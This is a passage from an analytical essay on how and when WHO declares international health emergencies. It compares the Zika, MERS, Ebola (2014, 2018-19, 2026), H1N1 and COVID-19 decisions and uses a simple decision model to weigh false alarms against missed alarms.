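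*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*, a paper on the lessons of the West African epidemic, proposed that WHO re-examine its criteria for declaring an international emergency after every major emergency. It suggested making a country's need for outside help a primary condition. This would have favoured an early declaration in Congo, where health services were weak, but would have been less useful in South Korea in 2015, where MERS spread through a leading hospital.

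None of the four explanations accounts for every row of the table. Missing knowledge explains Zika best, waiting for spread explains MERS and the early refusals on Congo, and the consequences of declaring explain the refusal of June 2019. The committees may all have followed one broad rule, such as "declare when the danger is large enough and a declaration would help". Outsiders can't test this, because the committees never published how large they thought the danger was.

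### Is inconsistency a fault?

Many lawyers think WHO has departed from the legal criteria for declaring an emergency. *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (Opinio Juris, 2020) argues, with COVID-19 as its main example, that WHO failed to properly interpret and apply the rules its member states wrote. When the COVID-19 committee did not recommend declaring an emergency in January 2020, a commentary from the O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University, described this as the second time in twelve months that WHO had not declared an emergency although the legal criteria were met.

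The lawyers' argument matters in practice because states agreed to report outbreaks quickly in return for rules about what WHO would do with their reports. A government deciding how soon to report wants to know what will follow. If a committee adds a test that isn't in the treaty, such as whether a declaration would bring "added benefit", the government can't prepare for it or argue against it, and nobody can check whether the committee applied it equally to rich and poor countries. WHO can't force states to comply, so it depends on their trust, and Mullen and colleagues warn that decisions that look political could undermine that trust. They also found that no committee had ever included an expert in global health law.

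The first argument for flexibility is that the old Regulations' fixed list of diseases failed against SARS. Health threats since then have varied widely. Polio became an emergency in 2014 because the world was close to eradicating it and risked losing that chance. A rule that required sustained spread between people would have suited MERS but been nearly irrelevant to Zika, which spreads mainly through mosquitoes. A rule based on death rates would have missed Zika, since the virus rarely kills. Anyone writing a precise rule has to base it on past outbreaks, and the next one may be dangerous in a way the rule doesn't cover.

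The reformers' proposals support this worry because they conflict. Mullen and colleagues want WHO to make clear that a risk of spread is enough. Hemmat and colleagues suggest that spread across countries or continents might show that an event meets the same condition. That could bring back the waiting that Mullen's team objects to. Hemmat's team would also reserve the word "extraordinary" for historic pandemics such as COVID-19 and use "unusual or unexpected" for ordinary emergencies, which would require a new treaty amendment.

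The two sides disagree more about fixed thresholds than about whether committees should give reasons. Nobody has found a fixed threshold that would suit influenza, Zika and polio equally well, and the defenders of flexibility are probably right that nobody will. But a committee should still explain which conditions it thinks are unmet, and why. The mpox committee did so in 2022 without any new rule. Its members remained divided, and some called the criteria themselves inadequate, but outsiders could see what the disagreement was about, which they could not do for the refusal on Congo in October 2018. Members may speak less frankly if governments can read their arguments, but WHO could reduce that risk by publishing the arguments without names.

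### Uncertainty about the cause, the spread and the effect of declaring

The committees on Zika, MERS and Congo all faced uncertainty, but they were uncertain about different things.

In the case of Zika, doctors could already see the harm but were unsure why it was happening. Research could determine whether the virus was causing it, and the answer would be valuable either way.

With MERS the doubt was mainly about spread, and the most convincing evidence would have come only after the best time to act had passed. Waiting for proof of spread is therefore riskier than waiting for proof of a cause, at least when the feared harm lies in the future. Yet the committees acted despite doubt about the cause and waited when the doubt was about spread.

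In Congo there was some doubt about the spread of Ebola, but by June 2019 the main disagreement was about how governments, airlines and donors would respond to a declaration, which better knowledge of the virus could not have settled. Clare Wenham, a researcher in global health policy, told Science Media Centre Spain that there is no robust evidence of what a declaration does or doesn't achieve, and that she and her colleagues had been seeking funding for years to study it. Both sides were therefore relying on forecasts that nobody had properly tested, including the committee members who opposed a declaration in June 2019 because they thought it would do more harm than good and the critics who wanted one.

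## Does an early declaration lead to a better outcome?

Two Ebola outbreaks centred on the DRC's Ituri and North Kivu provinces are the closest available comparison between a late declaration and an early one. In 2019 WHO declared an emergency 350 days after learning of the outbreak. In 2026 it did so two days after the Congolese government announced the outbreak. The second outbreak has been much worse. By 1 December 2026 the DRC had confirmed 12,484 cases and 6,162 deaths (Herriman, 2026, *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1*), compared with about 3,470 cases and nearly 2,300 deaths in the whole of the earlier outbreak.

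The outbreaks differed in so many other ways that their totals are very weak evidence of what either declaration did, even though the comparison looks bad for early declarations.

### The decision of 17 May

The earliest known suspected patient, a 59-year-old man, fell ill on 24 April and died in an Ituri hospital three days later, according to Asadu (2026), in *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency*. Health authorities first heard of the outbreak through social media on 5 May, when 50 people had already died. On 14 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa began testing 13 blood samples from Ituri, and eight were positive for Bundibugyo virus. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, call this the DRC's 17th Ebola outbreak but only the third epidemic of this species anywhere. The DRC and Uganda both announced outbreaks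 on 15 May, and Tedros declared the international emergency early on 17 May.

Ituri then had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Tedros acknowledged that nobody knew the true numbers, but he argued that the evidence suggested "a potentially much larger outbreak" than doctors had detected. Most samples had tested positive, although they came from several areas. People were dying in clusters across the province, and at least four health workers had died. Two travellers from the DRC, with no apparent link to each other, had also been found to have the virus in Kampala, Uganda, within 24 hours of each other.

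The two travellers were strong evidence of a large outbreak, because few infected people travel to a foreign capital. If one in a hundred did, two unconnected travellers would suggest about 200 infections. The true fraction is unknown, but any plausible figure implies far more than eight cases.

Tedros also used the uncertainty to argue that the outbreak met the treaty's third condition, saying that it required international cooperation partly "to understand the extent of the outbreak", according to WHO. The Zika committee had also wanted an emergency declared to find something out, but in 2026 doctors already knew the cause and what it did to people.

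The quick decision led to a minor error in WHO's statement. The first version reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, about 1,000 km from the centre of the outbreak. A second test was negative, and WHO corrected the statement the same day. The argument for an emergency didn't depend on that case.

A Director-General who took longer to decide might have reached the same decision. The committee's objections from 2018 and 2019 would have been harder to defend in May 2026, because two cases had already left the DRC and the response had barely begun.

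### Declaring before the committee met

Tedros declared an emergency before the committee met, and told WHO's member states on 19 May, "I did not do this lightly" (WHO, 2026). The committee met later that day and agreed with him. Formal temporary recommendations followed on 22 May (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

Early commentary accepted the order of steps. Völkerrechtsblog treats it as consistent with Article 12 and praises the declaration for its speed. The Independent Panel, the pandemic-preparedness group on which Joanne Liu served, writes in *The events of 2026 show why the world cannot wait* (2026) that the decision "underscored the gravity of the moment". Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, complained that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing", according to Anderson (2026) in Health Policy Watch. Tedros replied that Rubio might not understand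 the Regulations, under which WHO supports a country's work but doesn't replace it.

Even if it was lawful to declare the emergency before the committee met, doing so may have made the committee less independent. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg, told reporters that "our prime aim was to support the decision" and to decide whether the event was an emergency. Members who meet two days after a public declaration can hardly reject it without embarrassing the Director-General and confusing governments that have started to act. In May 2026 this probably made no difference, because the evidence was strong. It would matter more if a future Director-General acted alone on weak evidence, because the committee would find it hardest to disagree when it was most needed as a check.

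### From eight cases to more than 12,000

The table shows the growth of the outbreak in the DRC. The weekly averages are calculated from the totals.

| Date of count (2026) | Confirmed cases | Deaths among them | Provinces affected | Average new cases per week since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 | – | 1 | – |
| 24 June | 1,000 | 254 | 3 | 178 |
| 30 July | 3,605 | 1,587 | – | 507 |
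| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 6 | 568 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 | 7 | 524 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 8 | 474 |
| 1 December | 12,484 | 6,162 | 8 | 436 |

*Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (Langtree, 2026) gives the count for 30 July and reports that the outbreak was by then the largest ever recorded in the DRC. New cases have fallen slowly since August, but the DRC was still confirming more than 400 a week at the end of November.

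The share of confirmed patients who had died rose from 25% in June to 49% in December. The June figure was probably too low, because many patients had only just been diagnosed and some would die later. Even the later death counts may be incomplete. Reuters' *Congo's Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak* (2026) describes a satellite image analysis suggesting that the official toll is much too low in two of the worst-hit areas.

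The committee met again on 18 August and called the outbreak's continuing growth in the DRC "of grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee advised that the emergency should continue but that the outbreak was still not a pandemic emergency. After its third meeting, on 17 November, WHO called for faster trials of vaccines and treatments. Tribune Online's *Ebola* (2026) reports that the committee was also worried about infections from unsafe injections in health facilities.

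Few people outside the DRC have caught the virus. Uganda confirmed 20 cases and Kenya nine, with two deaths in each country, and there were isolated cases in France and Nigeria, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). WHO originally assessed the risk as high for the region and low for the world, and that has been accurate so far. The declaration was not a false alarm, since the outbreak turned out to be much larger than the first counts indicated.

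### The race to 1,000 cases

The 2026 outbreak reached 1,000 confirmed cases on 24 June, 40 days after the DRC announced it, according to *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*. The earlier outbreak took an estimated seven to eight months to reach 1,000 cases, more than five times as long. Its total rose from 216 in mid-October 2018 to 1,220 on 12 April 2019, so at an even pace it would have reached 1,000 in early March. New cases were speeding up by April, so the actual date was probably somewhat later in March. The earlier totals included probable cases, so reaching 1,000 confirmed cases would have taken slightly longer still.

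Both of these periods start when officials announced the outbreak, not when the virus began to spread. WHO's Anaïs Legand estimated in May 2026 that the virus had probably been spreading for about two months. In June and July the confirmed total doubled roughly every 20 days. If the virus spread at the same pace before anyone noticed it, the outbreak doubled three times in those two months, growing eightfold. At that pace, it would grow about 7% in the two days that Tedros saved by not waiting for the committee. Most of the delay in 2026 therefore came before WHO had anything to declare. The 2018 outbreak may also have spread unnoticed for a while, so the difference between the two head starts is uncertain.

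Doctors missed the virus partly because its early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in Ituri. Local laboratories' usual Ebola tests also failed to detect the Bundibugyo species behind this outbreak, because they were designed for the Zaire species, which caused the 2018 one. According to Anderson, the only laboratory in the country that could identify Bundibugyo was in Kinshasa, so samples had to travel 1,700 km.

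The early growth in confirmed cases also partly reflects better testing. On 20 May the DRC had 51 confirmed cases and almost 600 suspected ones, so testing the backlog would have confirmed many more cases even if the virus had stopped spreading that day. *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response* warns that expanded testing and surveillance, together with insecurity, made the apparent growth hard to interpret.

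Ebola's incubation period also makes the declaration's effect harder to judge. It can last 21 days, so a person infected on the day of the declaration might not have fallen ill until 7 June. Many of the 363 cases the DRC had confirmed by 2 June must have come from infections that no response to the declaration could have prevented.

### What responders could do

There was no approved vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, so health workers could not repeat the ring vaccination of 2018. In May 2026, doses of the most promising candidate were six to nine months from being ready for a trial, according to Anderson. Ring vaccination with an experimental vaccine reportedly began on 30 November, more than six months after the declaration, by which time the DRC had over 12,000 cases.

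The lack of a vaccine can't be the whole explanation, however. The two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007–08 and in the DRC in 2012, ended after 149 and 57 cases, also without a vaccine. Responders can stop Ebola without one by finding patients early, isolating them, monitoring their contacts, and burying the dead safely.

In the DRC this work has largely failed to keep up. In mid-November health workers were following 82% of the contacts they had identified, according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026). But Reuters reports that only 15% of new cases were coming from known contacts, so most of the people who fell ill were not on the health workers' lists. WHO (2026) reports that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks to 17 November occurred outside treatment centres. Patients who die at home have often spent their most infectious days among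 relatives.

Conflict makes it harder to find such patients. WHO verified at least 94 attacks on health care in the DRC in the first six months of the emergency. In November, fighting trapped health workers in a maternity ward near Mongbwalu for more than 24 hours, and WHO then moved its team out of the area (Yeni Şafak, *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000*, 2026). Responders in 2018–19 also faced armed groups and mistrust, but in 2026 the fighting in Ituri had escalated in the two months before the declaration, and more than 100,000 people had newly fled their homes.

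Völkerrechtsblog reports that before the outbreak began, the United States had cancelled about 80% of its aid agency's global health awards, which ended the work of thousands of community health workers who would have reported unusual illness. Tedros said of the late detection that it would be "very difficult to associate it with funding alone", because laboratories had used the wrong kind of test and had not simply run out.

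The declaration did bring some money and supplies. WHO had released $3.9 million from its own emergency fund by 20 May, and the European Union provided €15 million and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies. But the needs grew much faster. Over the summer, WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, sought $518 million for a continent-wide response plan. By late November they needed $1.576 billion for the next six months. Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, called the coordination between the DRC and its donors "a collective failure".

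WHO also asked the affected governments twice in May to make sure that health workers received their salaries on time, with hazard pay where appropriate. It evidently expected late pay to be a problem, although its recommendations don't show how many workers were affected. A nurse who hasn't been paid for months has less reason to stay in a ward where colleagues are dying. By 1 July, 102 of the DRC's 1,460 confirmed patients were health workers.

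Some of the side effects the committee feared in 2019 also appeared. Besides the American travel ban, Canada suspended immigration documents for 90 days for residents of the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan. Uganda closed its border with the DRC ten days after the declaration, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* (2026). The declaration may have encouraged these measures, but it was not the only possible cause. Canada linked its restrictions to the football World Cup, and Uganda already had Ebola patients in its capital.

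### Why Uganda fared better

Uganda faced the same virus under the same declaration, also without a vaccine, and stopped it after 20 cases. Langtree dates the end of Uganda's outbreak to 28 July, though *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness* gives 27 August. In August, the committee commended Uganda for controlling the virus quickly.

Uganda had a much easier task. Of its first 19 patients, 14 had caught the virus abroad, so health workers had only a handful of local infections to trace. The first two patients were in intensive care in Kampala, while many patients in Ituri were at home in places that health workers couldn't safely reach. Uganda also postponed the Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to 2 million people. It is unclear whether closing the border helped. The closure may have kept some infected travellers out or, as WHO had warned,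 pushed them towards informal crossings.

The declaration is unlikely to explain Uganda's success. Uganda had already contained Ebola in June 2019, when the disease spread there from Congo and WHO had not yet declared an emergency. On both occasions, Uganda had experienced health services and few imported cases. A declaration may still help countries in Uganda's position by prompting them to prepare. This benefit would be easy to overlook, because a country that detects its first case quickly never has an outbreak large enough to compare with others.

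### Why a growing outbreak doesn't prove failure

WHO declared an emergency quickly in 2026 partly because the outbreak already looked large and dangerous. This alone would make early declarations look ineffective, even if they helped. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than other hospital patients because doctors send the sickest people there.

A declaration can also do a lot of good even if the outbreak keeps growing. Suppose that each patient infects an average of 1.5 other people, and that a patient in isolation infects nobody. If a declaration brings in enough staff to isolate 20% of patients, the average falls to 1.2. The outbreak still grows, but after six rounds of infection there are about 3 new cases for every original one, instead of about 11. Someone who looked only at the case counts would see new infections triple after the declaration and might conclude that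 it had failed, although it had prevented nearly three-quarters of the infections in the sixth round.

A declaration prevents harm only through the response that backs it. If it brings no additional staff, tests or safe access, it changes neither the share of patients in isolation nor the course of the outbreak. Asadu recalls that experts thought the 2024 mpox declaration had done little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to the affected countries quickly.

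This also limits what we can learn about 2019 from the 2026 outbreak. The 2019 declaration came late in an outbreak with an effective vaccine, while the 2026 declaration came early in an outbreak without one. WHO's critics in 2018 and 2019 wanted an early declaration in an outbreak with a vaccine, and neither outbreak shows what that would have achieved. It might have helped more than the 2026 declaration, because extra money and staff could have gone into vaccinating more people.

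### What would measure the effect

Case totals are a poor measure of a declaration's effect because many other things also influence them. It would be more useful to measure intermediate steps, such as how quickly patients are isolated after falling ill, what share of new cases were already on contact lists, when laboratories receive the right tests, and when promised money arrives. With weekly figures for these from before and after a declaration, researchers could look for changes not explained by plans made before the declaration.

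In 2026, timing alone would not show whether WHO's emergency declaration prompted a response. The DRC announced its outbreak two days before the declaration, and Africa CDC declared a continental emergency at around the same time. A donor who sent money in late May could have been responding to any of these, or to the news from Kampala. Researchers would need records of why donors and ministries acted, such as internal memos or interviews soon after the decision.

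Researchers could compare outbreaks that WHO graded equally serious in its internal system but did not all declare international emergencies. Outbreaks that closely divided an emergency committee would be especially useful, because the declared and undeclared ones are likely to be similar. But WHO has declared only nine emergencies since 2009, over very different diseases, so even a careful comparison would leave wide uncertainty.

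A model could then estimate how many cases the changes prevented. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected the 2026 outbreak three months ahead, under different assumptions about the percentage of patients health workers isolated. To estimate a declaration's effect with such a model, researchers would also have to know how much the declaration raised that percentage.

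## How should false alarms be weighed against missed alarms?

A Director-General has to decide whether to declare an emergency without knowing how much good it will do. Simple arithmetic shows how much the decision depends on the size of that benefit, and how likely a threat must be to justify a declaration.

### The basic rule

The rule uses four quantities:

- p, the probability that the threat is real;
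- L, the harm that a real threat would do without a declaration;
- e, the share of that harm that a declaration would avert;
- F, the cost of a false alarm, for example in lost trade and needless fear.

Suppose a threat is real with probability p and would cause harm L if WHO did not declare an emergency. The expected harm without a declaration is then pL. If WHO does declare an emergency and the threat is real, the declaration averts a fraction e of the harm, leaving (1 − e)L. If the threat is not real, the declaration causes harm F without any benefit. The expected harm with a declaration is therefore p(1 − e)L + (1 − p)F.

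Declaring is better when this sum is smaller than pL, which simplifies to peL > (1 − p)F. In words, the harm that WHO can expect to avert must exceed the false-alarm cost that it can expect to cause. Solving for p gives:

p > F / (F + eL)

The right-hand side is the declaration threshold, the probability above which declaring is better than not. Suppose a real threat would do 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, so that F = 1 and L = 100. The threshold then depends only on e.

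| Share of the harm that a declaration averts (e) | Declaration threshold |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0% | no probability is high enough |

Two experts who agree that there is a 30% chance of a pandemic can therefore disagree about declaring an emergency because one expects governments to act on the declaration and the other doesn't. Nobody has measured e for any declaration, and the one in May 2026 brought much less help than the outbreak required.

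A low threshold means accepting many false alarms. If WHO declared emergencies over 20 separate threats, each with a 5% chance of being real, an average of 19 would be false alarms. With e at 20%, those 19 would do 19 units of harm and the one true alarm would avert 20, so the policy's benefit would roughly equal its harm.

F covers only the harm from a false alarm, but closed borders also hurt a country with a real outbreak. The rule can account for this if e is the benefit of a declaration minus the damage it does. If the two are equal, e is zero, and WHO should not declare an emergency even when it is certain of the threat. The committee made roughly this argument about Ebola in Congo in June 2019, when hardly anyone doubted that the threat was real.

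### When waiting is better

The basic rule compares declaring now with never declaring, but WHO can also wait for better evidence. Waiting avoids some false alarms but gives a real threat time to grow.

Suppose the threat has a 10% probability of being real, with F = 1, L = 100 and e = 20% as before, and a study will soon settle the question. WHO could wait for the result and declare an emergency only if the study confirms the threat. By then a declaration would avert less of the harm.

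| Choice | Harm if the threat is real (10%) | Harm if it is not (90%) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never declare | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Declare now | 80 | 1 | 8.9 |
| Wait, while e falls to 15% | 85 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Wait longer, while e falls to 10% | 90 | 0 | 9.0 |

The short wait is the best choice here, even though the probability is already twice the threshold. The longer wait is worse than declaring at once. The break-even point comes when e has fallen to 11%.

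How soon that happens depends on how fast the outbreak grows. Assume that e halves each time the outbreak doubles. WHO's longest worthwhile wait for the study is then about 17 days if the outbreak doubles every 20 days, as Ebola did in the DRC in the summer of 2026, and about five days if it doubles every six. Waiting is less useful when the threat is more likely to be real. At a probability of 50%, the longest worthwhile wait is about a day and a half for the slower outbreak and less than half a day for the faster one.

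These figures assume that the study will be conclusive. A study that leaves doubt justifies a shorter wait, and waiting makes little sense if no study is coming.

Sometimes a declaration helps produce the evidence, as the Zika committee hoped when it put research at the centre of its recommendations. This reduces the harm from a false alarm, because WHO can discover the mistake and withdraw the declaration. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm by disrupting trade evenly over a year. If WHO discovers the mistake through research after three months and the disruption stops, the harm is 0.25, and with e at 20% the threshold falls from 5% to about 1%.

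In practice the saving would be smaller, because tourists cancel in the first week and a government that has closed its border may be slow to reopen it. Committees can be slow too. The Zika committee kept the emergency going for five months after accepting that the virus caused birth defects.

### The 2009 influenza declaration

WHO's first declaration under the current Regulations, over H1N1 influenza in April 2009, is the one critics most often call a false alarm. In June WHO also moved to Phase 6, a full pandemic, on its separate scale for influenza. The great majority of people who fell ill did not need hospital treatment. Some commentators accused WHO of rushing to Phase 6 to enrich vaccine manufacturers, because some governments' contracts to buy vaccine took effect at that phase.

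After a year-long investigation, a committee of outside experts reported in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011) that it had found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on any decision. WHO had delayed declaring Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading through communities in several regions. Chan said the findings cleared WHO of the charge that it had declared "a fake pandemic", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee nears final review of WHO performance on H1N1 pandemic* (2011).

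The reviewers held that critics who accused WHO of exaggeration could fairly judge it only by what it knew at the time. The early figures were alarming. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August 2009 a council of scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The later estimate of actual deaths was about a fifth of the middle of that range, or about 12,000. But 87% of those who died were under 65, whereas seasonal influenza mostly kills the old.

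The virus was a real threat that turned out milder than many experts feared. The basic rule doesn't fit this case well because it treats threats as either real or not. A better calculation would average the harm over several possible levels of severity, weighted by how likely each one is. That average was still very uncertain in mid-2009, when governments had to order vaccine to get it in time.

The reviewers faulted WHO for making an honest decision look suspicious. WHO kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret until the pandemic was over, and only then disclosed that five of them and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. It now publishes members' names. It also gave no notice or explanation when it changed a web page that had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO can therefore reduce some of the harm from a false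 alarm by changing how it behaves when it raises one.

The reviewers did not assess whether the response was worth its cost, so we can't get a value for F from their report. The report also doesn't show whether WHO's threshold is too high or too low. Even if the 2009 declaration counts as a false alarm, it is hard to find another among WHO's nine declarations. If WHO had often considered doubtful threats and declared an emergency whenever the probability reached 5%, it would have had many more false alarms. WHO may have required much stronger evidence than that, or most of the doubtful threats may never have reached a committee.

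### The late declaration on Ebola in 2014

Five years later WHO made the opposite mistake. *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, an Associated Press investigation published by CBS News, describes the internal discussion. On 4 June 2014 a WHO scientist told headquarters that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency over Ebola in West Africa. Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for epidemic diseases, replied the next day that a declaration wouldn't help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. A memo to Chan on 10 June warned that even convening a committee "could be seen as a hostile act".

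Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. By July 2015, more than 27,000 people had been infected and more than 11,000 of them had died, according to PBS's *Ebola Outbreak Exposed "Organizational Failings" at WHO*. A WHO spokeswoman denied that politics had played any part in the timing, according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*.

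The reviewers were much harsher than those of 2011. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), outside experts whom WHO appointed at its Executive Board's request, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. Warnings from experienced staff either did not reach senior leaders or did not impress them. Ashish Jha of Harvard, who worked on a separate review, called the delay in sounding the alarm "the most egregious failure", according to Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015). All four panels that examined the epidemic concluded that WHO's slowness was a significant reason it was not contained, according to *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*.

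In her reply, Briand argued that a declaration would do little good and some harm. In terms of the rule, she was doubting e, as the committee on Congo did five years later. Fear of a false alarm doesn't explain her reply, because by early June this was already the largest Ebola outbreak on record.

What followed the August declaration gives some support to both sides. The United States promised up to 3,000 troops and more than a dozen field hospitals, and Cuba sent more than 400 health workers. But Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's work on Ebola, said many people had reacted by restricting travel instead of sending help. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel counted more than 40 countries that went beyond WHO's advice. It also credited a UN mission that began in September with mobilising political and financial support, which suggests that the declaration hadn't been enough.

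It is unclear how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved. More than 90% of the deaths came after 8 August, but a declaration in June would not have prevented most of them alone. If it had prevented 5%, it would have saved about 550 people.

Declarations could do less harm to affected countries if WHO were able to stop other states from imposing needless restrictions. The 2011 reviewers called the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural weakness of the Regulations, and the Ebola panel asked the next review committee to examine options for sanctions. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) argued that states were unlikely to agree. Those that had restricted travel believed that WHO and the affected countries had already failed to meet their own obligations.

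### Whose costs count?

The panel lists the criticism WHO received for declaring an emergency over influenza in 2009 among the reasons for the 2014 delay. If that is right, being accused of raising a false alarm contributed to WHO's later failure to raise one in time.

The rule shows how this can happen. F and L should measure harm to the world, but the official who decides may also consider blame. Suppose critics would blame her equally for a false alarm and a missed one, and that declaring protects her completely from blame if the threat is real. Then F and L are equal for her and e is 1, so her threshold is 50%, even if the right threshold for the world is 5%.

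*Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015) proposed moving the decision from the Director-General to a "transparent and politically protected" standing committee. Such a committee might worry less about offending governments, but its independence wouldn't guarantee earlier declarations. A committee three times advised against declaring an emergency over Ebola in Congo, without a Director-General publicly pressing it to do so.

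### Do false alarms teach people to ignore warnings?

Officials often fear that too many false alarms will make people ignore a true one. That effect can raise the threshold considerably. Suppose one false alarm makes governments respond a little less to the next real threat, so that a declaration averts 18% of the harm instead of 20%. With L at 100, this adds 2 to F, raising it from 1 to 3 and the threshold from 5% to 13%. If the distrust lasted through five real threats, F would be 11 and the threshold 35%.

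Tornado warnings in the United States are useful for studying the effect because forecasters issue so many and about 75% are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the country with different false-alarm rates, using casualty records from 1986 onward. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

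Survey results are less consistent. *Cry Wolf Effect?* compared the answers of 4,162 people in four surveys in the south-eastern United States with the record of warnings in their counties. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they took shelter, so the paper concluded that the worry about complacency may be overblown. Trainor and colleagues (2015) did find less protective action in counties with more false alarms. But people's impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the record, and they disagreed about what counted as a false alarm. For example, if a tornado passes five miles away, some people may think the warning was right and others may think it was wrong.

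Each method has a weakness. Casualty records show what happened, but nobody can randomly assign false alarms to towns, so places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that the researchers did not measure. Surveys rely on what people say they did or would do.

Reducing false alarms can also lead to more missed alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false before the deadly tornadoes of 2011, and that a local forecaster had no doubt the false alarms killed people. It also reports that forecasters have since been missing more storms.

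These results are a poor guide to how governments behave. A family in Alabama may hear several warnings a year and has minutes to decide. Governments have received nine WHO declarations in seventeen years, so they have had fewer chances to get used to false alarms, and their scientists can examine the evidence for days. But acting on a declaration can cost a government billions, and ministers may long remember buying vaccine they didn't need.

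There seems to be no comparable study of governments. The best-documented example of a false alarm causing a later failure is the Ebola delay, when criticism of the earlier alarm made WHO more reluctant to warn but didn't make governments less willing to listen.

### January 2020: a divided committee

The committee on COVID-19 had to weigh the two errors within days. According to its statement (WHO, 2020), members "expressed divergent views" when they met on 22 January, and the committee advised against a declaration. Tedros asked them to meet again the next day, after China announced it was closing down transport in Wuhan.

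By then China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. A quarter of the cases were severe. An early estimate put the reproduction number between 1.4 and 2.5, well above the level at which an outbreak can sustain itself. Chinese officials reported a fourth generation of cases in Wuhan, and Japan, Thailand, South Korea and Singapore had cases that came from China. This was close to the sustained transmission that the MERS committee had looked for and never found. Several members of the committee on the Wuhan outbreak still thought it was too early to declare an emergency, "given its restrictive and binary nature".

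Tedros declared the emergency a week later, on 30 January, after a trip to China and with the committee's support. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in *COVID-19* (2021) that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

The waiting example can be used to estimate roughly how much harm the week's delay did. Cases outside China rose from 98 on 30 January to 176 on 4 February, doubling about every six days, though some of the increase came from wider testing. At that rate, a week would be too long to wait even if the threat had only a 10% chance of being real, and the evidence on 23 January put the chance far above 10%.

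The week probably mattered little, because most governments did not act on the declaration. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called February 2020 "a lost month". Many countries acted only in March, after WHO had described COVID-19 as a pandemic and their own hospitals were starting to fill. The panel thought governments had not understood the threat and, without certainty about how bad it would be, had seen "wait and see" as cheaper than acting. It did not blame earlier false alarms for the delay.

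### The precautionary approach

The panel mainly proposed changing what WHO assumes when evidence is missing. In early January 2020, WHO told countries that the virus might be spreading between people, but the panel thought WHO should have told them to assume it was. Under the panel's proposal, WHO would assume sustained spread between people for any new pathogen of this type "unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise". The panel also wanted WHO to base future declarations on the precautionary principle "where warranted", as with respiratory infections.

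The basic rule supports this for fast-spreading respiratory viruses. L may be enormous and e falls quickly with every week of delay, so the threshold is low and waiting is harmful. Part of the proposal also has little downside, because WHO can advise hospitals to protect their staff as if a virus were contagious without declaring an emergency.

Under this approach, WHO would probably have declared an emergency over MERS immediately in 2013, because it was a new respiratory virus and no one knew how easily it spread. By May 2014 investigators had traced enough contacts to provide specific evidence that the virus was not spreading well outside hospitals, and WHO could have ended the emergency. The false alarm would have lasted perhaps a year. Whether it would have been worthwhile depends on how much trade and travel the Gulf states would have lost, and on whether hospitals in countries such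 as South Korea would have prepared better.

One objection is that the panel asked for two things that are hard to combine: "clear, objective and published criteria" and precaution "where warranted". It did not say how likely or how severe a threat must be to warrant precaution, so two committee members could accept the principle and still vote in opposite ways, as they can under the present definition.

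Precautionary measures can also do serious harm. An affected country may lose its tourists and export markets over a virus that turns out to be mild, and governments that expect this will be slower to report the next cluster of pneumonia. The panel believed that the Regulations already put too much weight on preventing restrictions. That may be true for a disease like COVID-19, but a rule based on that pandemic could be wrong for the next new virus.

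The panel supported its case with a review of 28 countries, which found that those that acted early "fared much better". It had picked the countries partly for having the best, worst and median death rates, which makes it easier to find some trait that separates success from failure. Several of the successful countries had also been through SARS and built stronger systems since, so acting early was not their only advantage. The finding is plausible, but it concerns what governments did, and earlier declarations would help only if more governments acted on them.

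### Intermediate alert levels

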